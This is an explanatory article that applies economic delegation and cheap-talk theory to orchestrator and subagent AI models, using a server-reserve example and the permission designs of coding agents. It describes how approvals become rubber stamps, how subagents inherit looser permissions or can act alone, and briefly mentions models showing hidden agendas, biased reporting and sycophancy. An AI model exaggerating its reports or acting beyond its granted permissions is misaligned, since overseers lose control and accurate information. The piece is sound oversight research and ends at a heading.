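# When an orchestrating model should grant subagents authority rather than request advice

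## What does an orchestrator choose between when it grants authority or asks for advice?

An orchestrator is an AI model that splits a task into parts, assigns them to other models, called subagents, and is responsible for the combined result. The orchestrator and its subagents are usually large language models, which are trained on text and can use tools to search files, run commands and call other software. When a developer asks a coding assistant why a web page loads slowly, the assistant may start one subagent to search the code and another to check the server logs, then write its answer from their findings. Coding products from several companies had this pattern built in by March 2026, when the programmer Willison (2026) collected links to their documentation.

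Somebody also has to decide what to do about the findings. The orchestrator can grant a subagent authority, which is the right to choose an action and carry it out without the orchestrator's approval of that action. Or it can ask for advice, which is a report or recommendation that it remains free to follow, change or ignore. Economists have long studied the same choice for managers whose workers are better informed than they are. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) describes it as a choice between delegation and communication. The subagent has seen things that the orchestrator has not, so its choice would draw on more information, but it may be aiming at a slightly different result.

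Suppose a company is about to launch a product, and an orchestrator must reserve spare server capacity for the day. If it reserves too little, the site goes down, and if it reserves too much, the company pays for idle machines. A subagent has read the traffic logs. The orchestrator could let the subagent set the reserve, or it could ask the subagent to recommend a level and then set the reserve itself.

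### Reading, proposing and acting

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a subagent named Explore that can search and read a codebase but has no tools for writing or editing files. Anthropic says a subagent works in its own context window (the text a model has in view) and returns only a summary. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's Codex agent, describes a comparable "explorer" alongside a "worker" that implements fixes. If the launch subagent were set up like the explorer, it could read the logs and recommend a reserve but could not change the servers.

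Other subagents can attempt an action that then waits for approval. Claude Code shows the request and the subagent's name in the user's main session, where the user can allow or deny that one call. Codex works in much the same way, but in an unattended run, where nobody can answer, the action fails and the parent receives the error. In Claude Code, only the user or the permission system can give this approval, and a message from the orchestrator or any other agent does not count. The orchestrator there therefore distributes authority within limits that somebody else has set, by choosing which kind of subagent to start and what instructions to give it.

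A subagent that has both tools and standing permission to use them acts without asking for approval. If the user's main session accepts file edits without asking, Claude Code runs subagents in that mode too, even if their definitions set a stricter one. Codex also applies the parent session's current approval settings to the subagents it starts. A subagent can therefore run with looser permissions than its developer intended.

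Language models that manage cloud services are the closest real systems to the launch example, and they mostly advise. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of such systems. The models mainly interpret goals, generate candidate actions and plan repairs, while other components check whether actions are feasible, authorize them and carry them out. In LLMSched, for instance, a language model proposes which machines should run which jobs, and a conventional optimizer revises the proposal to respect resource limits. Some newer systems let a model carry out repairs within fixed limits on its actions and resources.

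### Assigning work and transferring a decision

An orchestrator hands over the decision about the reserve only when the subagent both picks the level and can put it into effect. The amount of work a subagent does is a poor guide to how much it decides. A subagent that reads a million lines of logs and returns a table of hourly traffic has chosen what to leave out of the table, but it has decided nothing about the reserve. Nor does a subagent decide the level if it is told to "set the reserve to 0.6" and given the credentials to do so, even though it acts on the servers.

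*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind researchers, defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It distinguishes "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which the agent may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals it chooses itself.

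In this framework, how much authority to transfer depends largely on the task. Actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, need tighter control than drafting an email. Work that the orchestrator can check easily, such as code with automated tests, requires less trust in the agent doing it. If a task is too hard to check, the orchestrator should keep splitting it until each piece can be checked, which Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition". Authority also grows with an agent's record. A new agent works under mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while a trusted agent works mostly alone. An agent that delegates part of its work may pass on only the permissions that part needs, and a sudden drop in an agent's reputation should cancel its permissions at once.

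This design proposal lists what should bear on the grant more than it gives a rule for weighing one consideration against another. *How agents can delegate better* (Tomasev and Yadav, 2026), which advises Google Cloud customers, condenses part of the proposal into the principle that an agent should grant the minimum permissions an assignment requires. That is sound security practice, but the orchestrator can't identify the minimum until it has chosen between granting authority and asking for advice. A subagent that advises on the reserve needs only access to the logs, while one that sets the reserve also needs control of the servers.

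### The example in numbers

Let *y* be the reserve, as a fraction of the largest reserve the launch could need, and let θ (theta), the state, be the best value of *y*. To the orchestrator, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, but the subagent has learned θ exactly from the logs. The orchestrator's loss is the squared error, (*y* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

The developers, however, score the subagent on avoiding outages. Idle machines barely affect its score, so it scores best with a reserve of θ + *b*, where *b* is greater than zero and is called the subagent's bias. Its own loss is (*y* − θ − *b*)². Saying that the subagent "wants" θ + *b* is shorthand for this formula.

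Suppose the best level is 0.6 and the subagent's bias is 0.1. A subagent with authority reserves 0.7, and the orchestrator loses 0.01. With no information, the orchestrator would do best to reserve 0.5, which in this case also gives a loss of 0.01. If the best level were 0.9, the uninformed guess would give a loss of 0.16, while granting authority would still give a loss of only 0.01. A fair comparison therefore has to average over all states. It also has to account for how much of its knowledge the subagent would convey in its advice, given that it has a reason to exaggerate.

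This example is simpler than real cases. In practice, no one can learn the future from logs, and an orchestrator seldom knows *b*, although it does in this basic version. The example also lets a subagent order more than 1, so that the bias is the same size at the top of the range as elsewhere. These simplifications leave only the effects of the subagent's better information and its bias.

### Formal and real authority

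One party can hold the right to decide while another party's judgement determines the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and actual control over the decision real authority. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information.

Suppose the orchestrator keeps the final say over the reserve but approves whatever the subagent recommends. The subagent recommends θ + *b*, and the company reserves 0.7 when it should have reserved 0.6. The loss is the same as if the subagent had set the reserve itself, so the orchestrator's authority is only formal. An unbroken run of approvals does not by itself prove that authority is only formal, since an orchestrator that examined every recommendation and found each one sound would leave the same record. The test is whether the orchestrator would have stopped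 a bad recommendation, such as a reserve of 0.95.

Aghion and Tirole argue that increasing a subordinate's real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. They list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase this authority. Orchestrators can easily become overloaded. Claude Code lets twenty subagents run at once by default, and a model that receives twenty summaries would have difficulty questioning any of them.

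Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead session coordinates several "teammates". A teammate that starts in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval before it edits anything. Claude Code approves the plan in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, "without the lead reviewing it", so the approval involves no judgement by the lead. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, so a person may still stop them.

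People fall into the same habit. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, the software engineer Garg (2026) describes considering a rule that his orchestrator get his confirmation before launching any subagents. He dropped the idea, partly because he expected that he would soon approve the requests "on autopilot". Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, adds in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system can gain real authority by setting the options, even where managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a subagent that offers the orchestrator a choice between 0.7 and 0.8 has already ruled out 0.6.

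Permission settings can also mislead about who is able to act. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI) against 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. For each outcome, it looked for the smallest group of participants, human or model, that could bring it about. Codex's "Full Access" mode made only two more outcomes possible than the modes with approval (599 against 597), but it let the main assistant bring about all 599 alone, up from 53%.

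OpenCode's planning mode restricts file editing but leaves the command line open, and Chen and colleagues found that it could reach the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary building mode, none of which required a second participant. Even OpenCode's Explore subagent, which is nominally for looking around the code, could bring about all 537 alone. Gemini's planning mode, by contrast, removes the command line, and the reachable outcomes fall from 552 to 76. An orchestrator that believes it is only asking for advice should check the subagent's tools, because the subagent's title is a poor guide to what it can do.

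Adding subagents does not by itself add a check. A subagent with the same permissions as its parent is another party that can act alone, which Chen and colleagues call replication. Authority is separate only when an action needs both the parent and the subagent to participate. Their method can expose a missing approval step, but it doesn't measure how well anyone reviews, so it counts a careless reviewer as a full participant. They note that human approvers accept most permission prompts.

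### Where language models fit the theory and where they strain it

The information gap between orchestrator and subagent exists by design. Garg argues that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. In one of his sessions, two status checks pulled the full transcripts of running subagents into the main thread, adding tens of thousands of tokens (fragments of words) that every later turn carried along. This is one engineer's experience, but the same thing happens whenever an orchestrator loads full transcripts into its context. In the economists' setting, the manager often has no way to learn what the worker knows. Claude Code, however, keeps subagent transcripts on disk, so an orchestrator with access to them could read everything. It leaves them unread because they would add too many tokens to its context.

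A subagent's objectives can also differ from the orchestrator's, though less dramatically than the word "bias" suggests. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they note that models have shown such behaviour in controlled experiments. A badly specified reward also makes objectives differ without any hidden agenda, as with the launch subagent, whose developers gave it a lopsided score.

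Revocable permissions make it practical for an orchestrator to decide action by action whether to grant authority or ask for advice, but they also weaken any authority it grants. Economic models of delegation usually assume that the manager lets the worker's choice stand. An orchestrator that reviews every decision and reverses the ones it dislikes has gone back to taking advice, and a subagent that expects to be reversed may choose differently from the start. If an action can't be undone, revoking the permission afterward has no effect on it.

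The theory fits a subagent with no stable goal less well. It treats the bias, *b*, as a fixed number, but a language model's behaviour shifts with the instructions the orchestrator writes. An orchestrator could try to shrink the bias by adding a sentence about the cost of idle servers, whereas few managers can change an employee's incentives so easily. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever addresses it, may make a subagent reluctant to challenge a request. Its errors would then tend towards whatever the orchestrator seemed to expect, and no single *b* would describe them.

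An orchestrator and its subagent may also share weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In Claude Code, a subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it. Differences between the two then come from their instructions, what each has read, and chance variation in their outputs. Their aims are probably less likely to conflict, but having one check the other is probably also less useful, because a mistake the subagent tends to make may look right to the orchestrator too.

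Finally, an orchestrator can copy its adviser. Claude Code can start a "fork", a subagent that begins with the whole conversation so far and returns only its final result. An orchestrator can also ask ten fresh subagents the same question about the same logs. If each report equals θ + *b* plus an independent random error with variance σ², the average of *n* reports has an error variance of σ²/*n* but still has a bias of *b*. If *b* is 0.1, adding more subagents tends to bring the average closer to a reserve that is 0.1 too large.

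## When does a biased subagent do less harm by deciding than by advising?

An orchestrator that knows the subagent's bias can correct its high recommendations by subtracting the bias, but only while the subagent keeps recommending θ + *b*. If *b* is 0.1 and the subagent recommends a reserve of 0.7, the orchestrator reserves 0.6 and loses nothing. But the subagent's score is still best at a reserve of 0.7, so once the orchestrator starts subtracting 0.1, the subagent does better by recommending 0.8. If the orchestrator then subtracts 0.2, the subagent does better by recommending 0.9, and the escalation never settles.

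No other way of reporting exact numbers would be stable either. Suppose each message, whatever its wording, stood for a single value of θ, and the orchestrator reserved exactly that value. If the best level were 0.6, the subagent would gain by sending the message that stands for 0.7, and the orchestrator would be wrong to read it as 0.7.

Economists call messages like this cheap talk: they take no effort or resources to send, bind nobody, and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what such messages can convey when each side understands the other's incentives. They looked for equilibria, in which the sender has a rule for reporting, the receiver has a rule for responding, and neither would gain by changing its own rule alone. In every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the possible states into ranges and reports, in effect,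 only which range contains the true state.

### Why ranges work where exact numbers fail

Suppose the bias is 1/8 and the subagent can report only "low", for θ below 1/4, or "high", for anything above. The orchestrator's best response is to reserve the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.125 for "low" and 0.625 for "high". If the best level is 0.2, the subagent's preferred level is 0.325. Reporting "low" leaves the reserve 0.2 below that, while reporting "high" puts it 0.3 above, so the subagent does best by reporting truthfully. If it could report exact numbers, it would report slightly more than the launch needs, but with only two reports it can't exaggerate by a small amount.

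The cut must be at 1/4 because at that point the subagent is indifferent between reporting "low" and "high". At θ = 0.25 its preferred level is 0.375, halfway between 0.125 and 0.625. If the cut were at 0.3, a subagent that found a best level of 0.29 would gain by reporting "high", so "high" would no longer mean that the best level was above 0.3. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) cites the case of 1/8 to show how coarse advice becomes. Although the bias is only an eighth of the whole span, no equilibrium has more than two ranges.

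The same condition fixes every cut. Let a cut lie at *c*, with a range of length *L* below it and a range of length *M* above it. The orchestrator's two reserves are the midpoints, *c* − *L*/2 and *c* + *M*/2, and the point halfway between them is *c* + (*M* − *L*)/4. At the cut, the subagent wants *c* + *b*. For it to be indifferent, these two have to be equal, so

*M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *x*, the lengths are *x*, *x* + 4*b*, *x* + 8*b* and so on, and they have to add up to 1:

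*Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

The lowest range must have a positive length, which requires 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. The largest whole number *N* that satisfies this is the most ranges the subagent can report. Two ranges are possible only if the bias is below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, only one range remains, and a report that θ lies between 0 and 1 gives the orchestrator no information. Economists call this babbling. The orchestrator ignores the messages and reserves 0.5.

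The loss follows from the lengths. An orchestrator that picks the middle of a range of length *L* has an average squared error of *L*²/12 there, and θ falls in that range with probability *L*, so each range contributes *L*³/12. Adding up the ranges gives

loss under advice = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss if the *N* ranges were equal. The second is the extra loss from unequal ranges, which neither side can avoid because the subagent is biased. With a single range, the second term is zero and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

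### A bias of 0.04 in full

For *b* = 0.04, the subagent can report at most four ranges, because 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be below 1, and it is 0.96 for four ranges and 1.6 for five. The lowest range has length 1/4 − 0.24 = 0.01, and each later range is 0.16 longer than the one before it.

| Range the subagent reports | Length | Reserve | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | less than 0.0001 |
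| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.0004 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 | 0.0030 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 | 0.0098 |

The total is 0.0132, and about three quarters of it comes from the top range, so advice is vaguest when the launch needs the most capacity. An orchestrator that receives "more than 0.51" reserves 0.755 whether the best level is 0.55 or 0.95. In general, a subagent biased upwards can give precise low reports because they go against its bias, but its high reports are vaguer because the bias favours them whatever the best level is.

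Checking each cut individually confirms it. At θ = 0.51, for instance, the subagent's preferred value is 0.55, which is 0.205 away from both 0.345 and 0.755.

### What authority costs instead

A subagent with authority always reserves θ + *b*, so the orchestrator loses *b*² in every state. For *b* = 0.04, that loss is 0.0016, about an eighth of the loss under advice.

The formula shows that, in this example, authority does better whenever advice conveys anything, not only for the number chosen. When *N* is at least 2, *N*² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term of the loss under advice is at least *b*², and the first term adds to it.

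| Bias | Ranges | Loss under advice | Loss under authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Granting authority can do less harm than asking for advice even when the subagent's bias is large enough to reduce its advice to babbling. An orchestrator that learns nothing loses 1/12, while one that delegates loses *b*², which is smaller until *b* reaches 1/√12, or about 0.289. Above that point, the subagent's bias does more harm than its information does good, and the orchestrator should reserve 0.5 without consulting anyone.

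Authority has its greatest proportional advantage when the bias is small, because even a nearly unbiased subagent gives imprecise advice. Ranges that grow by 4*b* at each step soon become wide even if *b* is tiny. For small biases, the average range is roughly √(2*b*) wide, so a bias of 0.01 produces ranges that are about 0.14 wide on average. The orchestrator's typical error under advice is therefore proportional to the square root of the bias, while under authority it equals the bias. After squaring, the loss is about *b*/3 under advice and *b*² under authority, so halving the bias roughly doubles the ratio of the first loss to the second.

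Under advice, the reserve is right on average because the orchestrator always picks the middle of the range, but it is often far off in a particular case. Under authority, it is always slightly too high. With *b* = 0.04, advice comes closer than authority in about a quarter of all states, those near one of the four midpoints. An orchestrator that compared the two on only a handful of launches could therefore easily conclude that advice is better when it isn't.

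The subagent is also better off with authority. Its loss is zero when it decides, compared with 0.0148 when it advises (the orchestrator's 0.0132 plus *b*²). If it could commit to reporting θ exactly, its loss as an adviser would fall to *b*², or 0.0016. Cheap talk doesn't allow that commitment, so the subagent's freedom to exaggerate hurts both sides.

Dessein proved more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to communicate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about the environment. The better an orchestrator can already guess the answer, then, the less bias it should tolerate in whoever decides. Suppose earlier launches have already shown that the best reserve lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The span is now a fifth of what it was, and every threshold shrinks with it, so granting authority beats an uninformed decision only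 up to a bias of about 0.058. A subagent with a bias of 0.1 was worth trusting with the whole span, where its loss was 0.01 and that of an uninformed decision was 0.0833. On the narrower span its loss is still 0.01, but an orchestrator that simply reserved 0.6 would lose only 0.0033.

### Other equilibria and longer conversations

The table shows the best case for advice, in which the orchestrator and subagent settle on the greatest possible number of ranges. They could also settle on fewer. With a bias of 0.04, the loss is 0.0135 with three ranges, 0.0224 with two, and 0.0833 with babbling. Babbling is always an equilibrium, because if the orchestrator ignores all messages, the subagent has no reason to make them informative.

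*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of theory and experiments, describes several attempts to justify choosing one of these equilibria over the others. Sobel and Crawford favoured the one with the most ranges, partly because both sides prefer it before the sender learns the state. A criterion by Chen, Kartik and Sobel usually selects the same one. It rules out an equilibrium if a sender who observes the lowest state would rather reveal that state. An older criterion rules out an equilibrium if a sender could gain by using a new message that the receiver would believe. In these games, it rejects every equilibrium whenever at least one of them conveys information. The choice of equilibrium doesn't change the ranking, since fewer ranges only make advice worse.

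It is unclear how two parties would arrive at cuts at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51 on their own. Blume and colleagues doubt that reporting one's interval is an obviously natural way to use messages. An orchestrator could solve this coordination problem more easily than most managers, because it can write the cuts into the subagent's instructions. The loss of 0.0132 would remain.

The orchestrator might get more out of the subagent by asking follow-up questions, but only up to a limit. Blume and colleagues report that Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani found the most that any exchange of messages can achieve in this setting, even with a neutral mediator. Two rounds of face-to-face conversation can reach that limit if the bias is below 1/8. A deliberately unreliable channel, which sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one, can reach it if the bias is below 1/4. The noise helps because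 the receiver reacts less sharply to a message that might be random, which weakens the sender's incentive to exaggerate.

In the launch example, the limit is a loss of *b*(1 − *b*)/3. For a bias of 0.04, that is 0.0128, only slightly less than the 0.0132 from a single report. For any bias below 1/4, the limit is still more than *b*², so clever questioning doesn't make advice better than delegation as long as the answers remain cheap talk.

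### A conflict that depends on what the subagent finds

The launch subagent's bias has the same direction and size whatever the logs show. Real conflicts often vary more from case to case. For example, a subagent that reviews code might share the orchestrator's aims for almost every file and depart from them only where an honest report would lower its own score.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) studies a game of this kind. A manager has to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knows which of four states holds. In the first three states, both do best with the same project, which is A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. In the fourth, their interests are opposed, and the manager earns 120, 80 and 10 points from A, B and C, while the worker earns 10, 80 and 120.

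If each state has a probability of 1/4, the manager averages 72.5 points by giving the worker full authority. With advice, the manager's average depends on which of two equilibria occurs. In one, the worker can credibly separate only the first state from the rest, and the manager averages 67.5 points, so granting authority is better, as in Dessein's theorem. In the other, the manager averages about 74.1 points, so advice is better.

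In the better equilibrium, the manager randomizes. A worker in the conflict state would like to pass it off as the state in which both want C, but when the worker recommends C, the manager chooses C only 7 times in 11 and A the rest of the time. The worker therefore expects 80 points from pretending, the same as it would get for certain by recommending the compromise, B. So it sometimes recommends B, which makes a recommendation of C more reliable. A worker that decides for itself does not risk getting A, so it picks C.

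The orchestrator cannot use this escape for the reserve, because it always has one best response to each message and gains nothing by randomizing. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that most applications of the theory, including Dessein's, share this feature. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) summarizes earlier work by Ottaviani showing that uncertainty about the bias can also favour advice. Authority's advantage over advice is therefore most secure when the subagent's bias is steady and the orchestrator knows it well.

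### What the subagent chooses to learn

The example also assumes that the subagent knows θ perfectly. Ordinary noise in the logs would change the comparison little, because the error in the subagent's estimate of the best level adds the same amount to the orchestrator's loss whether the subagent decides or advises. But Garfagnini and colleagues cite a result by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty in which the agent sees only one dimension of the state, and either deciding or advising can then do less harm, even when the bias is small. The problem also changes if the orchestrator has evidence of its own, because it can weigh the subagent's advice against that evidence.

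Dessein's argument may be weaker when the subagent decides what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who can investigate which action is best for the expert and which is best for the decision-maker. The two actions are related but not identical. An expert with authority learns about its own best action and takes it. An expert that only advises expects the decision-maker to discount any information that serves the expert alone. Deimen and Szalay identify the conditions under which this expectation leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both sides. Under those conditions, advice outperforms delegation.

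Subagents often have this choice because limited tokens and tool calls force them to select what they read. A launch subagent with authority might spend its whole budget on the risk of outages, which determines its score, and never open the billing records. It would have more reason to read them if it had to persuade an orchestrator that also tries to avoid idle machines. This argument assumes that the subagent anticipates how the orchestrator will treat its report, and that the orchestrator discounts one-sided evidence. An orchestrator that accepts any fluent summary would not get this benefit from keeping the decision.

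### Yes-or-no decisions

Dessein's result also depends on the orchestrator being able to adjust its action by degrees. Many decisions are binary, such as whether to merge a change into the codebase. Garfagnini and colleagues study decisions of this kind, in which a principal must accept or reject a project and an agent gains more than the principal does when a good project goes ahead.

Suppose the orchestrator has to decide whether to switch on a backup data centre for a launch. Switching it on gains the orchestrator 1 if the launch needs it and loses 1 if not. Leaving it off gives 0. The chance that the launch will need the backup is 40%, so without further information the orchestrator leaves it off. The subagent extracts a signal *s* between 0 and 1 from the logs, and a higher signal means the need is more likely. In the simplest version of the model by Garfagnini and colleagues, the signal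 multiplies the odds of a need by *s*/(1 − *s*). An orchestrator that saw the signal itself would switch the backup on if *s* were at least 0.6.

Now suppose the subagent gains 2 when the backup proves necessary, and otherwise has the same payoffs as the orchestrator. With authority, it switches the backup on when the signal is above about 0.43. If it only advises, it recommends the backup for the same signals. The orchestrator should follow that recommendation, because the launch needs the backup 62.5% of the time on average across all signals above 0.43. The backup therefore goes on in the same cases either way, and the orchestrator does equally well.

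The orchestrator would rather reject signals between 0.43 and 0.6, but it can't tell them apart from stronger ones. With the reserve, it could lower the number when it distrusted a recommendation, and the subagent would then exaggerate more. A yes-or-no choice can't be adjusted by degree. The subagent has no reason to distort its advice further, because a plain "yes" already gets it what it wants. Garfagnini and colleagues explain that in the original model, the bias only reduces the principal's information and leaves the action right on average. In the yes-or-no case, more of the information gets through, but the bias also affects the decision.

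The equivalence ends when the bias is so large that a "yes" no longer justifies switching the backup on, which in this example requires the subagent's gain to exceed 6. The orchestrator would then ignore the recommendation and leave the backup off, which is better than letting the subagent switch it on almost regardless of the logs. If the orchestrator's default had been to switch the backup on, it would follow the advice at any bias, because a subagent that favours the backup and still advises against it must have seen a very weak signal.

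A user or model that allows or denies a single tool call is often making this sort of decision. If the approver knows only what the subagent recommends, and the bias is moderate, the approver's authority is only formal, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. A request to approve one particular reserve is different, because the subagent also picks the number to be approved or rejected.

### How people advise

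All of these results assume that the sender exaggerates whenever that benefits it and that the receiver allows for the exaggeration, but people only partly behave this way. In experiments by Cai and Wang, run mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender's ideal choice was higher by a fixed gap, which both players knew.

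When the gap was 4, the only equilibrium was babbling, and receivers should have chosen 5 whatever they heard. But the messages had a correlation of 0.39 with the secret numbers, and the receivers' choices had a correlation of 0.54 with the messages. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication, meaning that senders revealed more and receivers trusted them more than they would have in equilibrium. Smaller gaps produced more informative messages, as Sobel and Crawford's theory implies, but overcommunication also appeared at gaps of 1.2 and 2. Cai and Wang saw no clear sign that it faded over as many as 31 rounds.

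The extra information did the receivers little good. With a gap of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by choosing 5 every time. The messages did contain useful information, but the receivers misread them. When the message was "5", for example, the secret number averaged 3.25, so a receiver who knew the senders' habits should have chosen about 3.

Cai and Wang did not let receivers hand the choice to senders, but we can use their payoff formula to calculate what receivers would have earned by doing so if senders had always picked their own favourite number.

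| Gap | Advice in equilibrium | Advice as played | Authority, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.9 |

At the two smaller gaps, the receivers would have done better to let the senders decide, even though the senders were more honest than expected. Part of the advantage comes from the ceiling of 9, which stops a sender from overshooting when the secret number is already 9. Without the ceiling, giving the sender authority at a gap of 2 would be worth 83.6 points, the same as advice earned in actual play. At a gap of 4, authority does worst, as expected with so large a bias.

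Cai and Wang explain why senders reveal so much by sorting players by how many steps ahead they think. The simplest sender tells the truth. A sender one step up expects the receiver to trust it, so it names its own favourite number. A receiver who expects this subtracts the gap. That remedy failed at the start of this analysis because the subagent kept adjusting, but it works against a sender that stops after one step. The orchestrator would then lose nothing under advice and *b*² under authority, which reverses the ranking.

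Honesty itself seems to explain less than this limited foresight. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that the vast majority of truthful messages in their strategic setting were also the sender's best response to their beliefs about their opponents. These senders told the truth because they expected to benefit from it. If so, an orchestrator can't treat candor as a fixed trait, since a sender's reports may change once it expects a different response. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Minozzi and Woon, with two senders and one receiver, in which exaggeration did grow over time and communication broke down. Language models may depart from the theory in other ways, because their reporting habits come from training and instructions.

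### Who keeps the decision in experiments

In experiments reported in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) let an uninformed principal either hand the whole decision to an informed agent or keep it and receive a cheap-talk message. In one of their two games, delegation left both players worse off than truthful advice, and even worse off than babbling. Principals in that game almost always kept their authority, and agents told the truth.

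In the other game, babbling was the only equilibrium under communication, and delegation was better for both players. Principals delegated significantly more often than they asked for messages, as the theory implies. But a sizeable minority kept authority, and some of their agents gave them real information, although in equilibrium they should have given none. Lai and Lim explain this with the same kind of limited foresight. The principals who kept authority believed that their agents were not fully strategic and would reveal something useful. The agents' behaviour was consistent with that belief, so at least some of these principals had good reason to depart from the theory. Some principals may also have valued control for its own sake, as people do in other experiments that Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite.

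Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran their own four-state game with 466 participants in Amsterdam and varied the probability of the conflict state. In the three states where interests agreed, most workers told the truth or recommended the project that was best for both. In the conflict state, workers disclosed the conflict or declined to give any information in only 2% to 12% of cases.

Managers kept the decision 63% of the time when the conflict state had a probability of 1/4, 65% when it had 2/5, and 71% when it had 3/5. These differences are too small to establish a trend. Keeping the decision did not clearly earn managers more, either. In earlier rounds, when the experimenters imposed each arrangement, managers earned significantly more under communication than under delegation only when the probability was 2/5. Earnings did not differ significantly at the other two probabilities. Managers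 who had earned more under delegation in those rounds were more likely to choose it later, so they were apparently learning from results as well as following a general inclination.

The managers who delegated in these rounds could also rule out some of the projects, and nearly all of them did when conflict was more likely. In the last ten rounds of the second wave of sessions, managers no longer had that option and had to delegate the whole choice or none of it. They delegated in only 15% of cases when the conflict state had a probability of 2/5, and in 6% when it had a probability of 3/5. In theory, too, full authority is worse for the manager than advice at those levels of conflict.

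## Can the orchestrator grant only part of the authority?

An orchestrator can let the subagent set the server reserve but limit which levels it can choose. For example, it might allow any level up to 0.88 and have the permission system refuse anything higher. Economists call the permitted actions a delegation set, and a set that allows everything up to a limit is a cap. The orchestrator fixes the set before the subagent reads the logs, then accepts whatever the subagent picks from it. The orchestrator doesn't reward the subagent for good results, so the limits are its only influence on the choice.

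Bengt Holmström posed this problem in work published in 1977 and 1984. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), he proved that a best delegation set exists, and Melumad and Shibano solved for it in 1991 in the case where all states are equally likely, as they are in the server example.

### The best cap

Let the cap be *k*. The subagent reserves θ + *b* if that is below *k*, and otherwise it reserves *k*. The cap therefore binds only when θ is above *k* − *b*, and moving it slightly changes the reserve only in those states. The orchestrator should put the cap at the reserve it would choose if it knew nothing except that θ was one of them, which is their average:

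*k* = (*k* − *b* + 1)/2, so *k* = 1 − *b*.

With a bias of 0.12, the cap is 0.88. It binds whenever the best level is above 0.76, and the levels between 0.76 and 1 average 0.88.

Below 1 − 2*b* the subagent gets its way and the orchestrator loses *b*². Above that point the reserve is fixed at the middle of a range of length 2*b*, where the average squared error is (2*b*)²/12, or *b*²/3. Weighting the two parts by their lengths gives

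loss under the best cap = (1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss under full authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.0121 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

A cap is mainly useful for making a badly biased subagent worth using, and it hardly matters for a nearly unbiased one. Once the bias passes 0.289, full authority is worse than ignoring the subagent, but capped authority is still worth granting until the bias reaches 1/2. At that point the cap has fallen to 0.5, the lowest reserve the subagent would ever want, so the subagent has no choice left to make.

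Under the cap, small launches get too much capacity and the very largest get too little. When the best level is 1, for example, a cap of 0.88 leaves the site 0.12 short. Squared loss penalizes a shortage and a surplus of the same size equally. If outages are worse than idle machines, the orchestrator should set the cap above 1 − *b*.

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that no rule can beat the cap in this setting, even one that answers the subagent's report with a lottery over reserves. If the two instead communicate through a neutral mediator whose recommendations the orchestrator is free to ignore, the lowest possible loss at a bias of 0.12 is 0.0352, almost three times the loss under the cap. Most of the cap's benefit therefore depends on the orchestrator being unable to go back on it.

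### Leaving the choice alone

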